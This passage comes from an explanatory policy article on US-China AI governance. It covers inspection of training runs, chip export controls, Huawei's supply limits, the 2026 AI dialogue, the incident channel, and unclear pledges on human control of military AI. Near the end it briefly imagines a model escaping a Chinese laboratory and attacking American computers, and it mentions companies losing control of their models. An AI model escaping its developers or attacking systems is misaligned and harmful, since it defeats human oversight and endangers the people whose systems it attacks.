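An inspector who visited Horinger twice a year could miss an entire training run between visits, so the site would need tamper-resistant records or permanent monitoring. Detecting the hidden site would be even harder, because it would need only a tenth of Horinger's capacity. A lower threshold would catch smaller runs but would bring many more data centres under inspection.

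Great powers may refuse this degree of scrutiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the IAEA's system applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. Hacking ability is especially hard to inspect. An inspector can count artillery shells without making them less useful, but a country that reveals which software flaws its models can exploit gives its rival a chance to repair them.

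The value of chips as a bottleneck also depends on how quickly China can make its own. Huawei is short of both chips and the fast memory they need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much as Nvidia, but its output would still be only a ninth of Nvidia's because it would get less computing from each gigabyte.

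American policy could narrow the gap sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres.

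Export controls slow Chinese developers but also encourage them to switch to domestic chips, which American officials cannot count. Supporters of a treaty would like to offer chips as a reward for accepting inspection, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian power. That reward becomes less valuable as China makes more of its own chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

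When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment limits what a company may build or release. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists both commitments and describes the talks as an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said they would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the incident channel.

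On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). These positions fit the idea that a country confident of winning is less willing to accept limits. But Xi could expect common limits to slow the leading country's companies more than his own, so his appeal is weak evidence of what he would let inspectors see.

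The claim that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions rests on what officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Letting a drone choose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

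| Subject | Source of the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Both governments' published accounts, September | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' published accounts, September | Which incidents a country must report, and how soon |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |

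The incident channel could be more useful than its modest wording suggests. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, a quick explanation from Beijing might stop American officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Regular reports could also show each government how often the other's companies lose control of their models, which might change how dangerous they think the race is. But American law requires companies to disclose very little to federal officials, so the American government may have little to report.

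A treaty to slow AI development would also depend on each government's power over its own companies. The US government can make chemical companies report to it and admit inspectors, but it has no comparable power over large training runs or AI data centres, so it could not yet prove to China that American companies were keeping a promise to slow down. National rules may put a country's companies at a disadvantage until there is an agreement, but the country would need many of the same rules to carry out the agreement.
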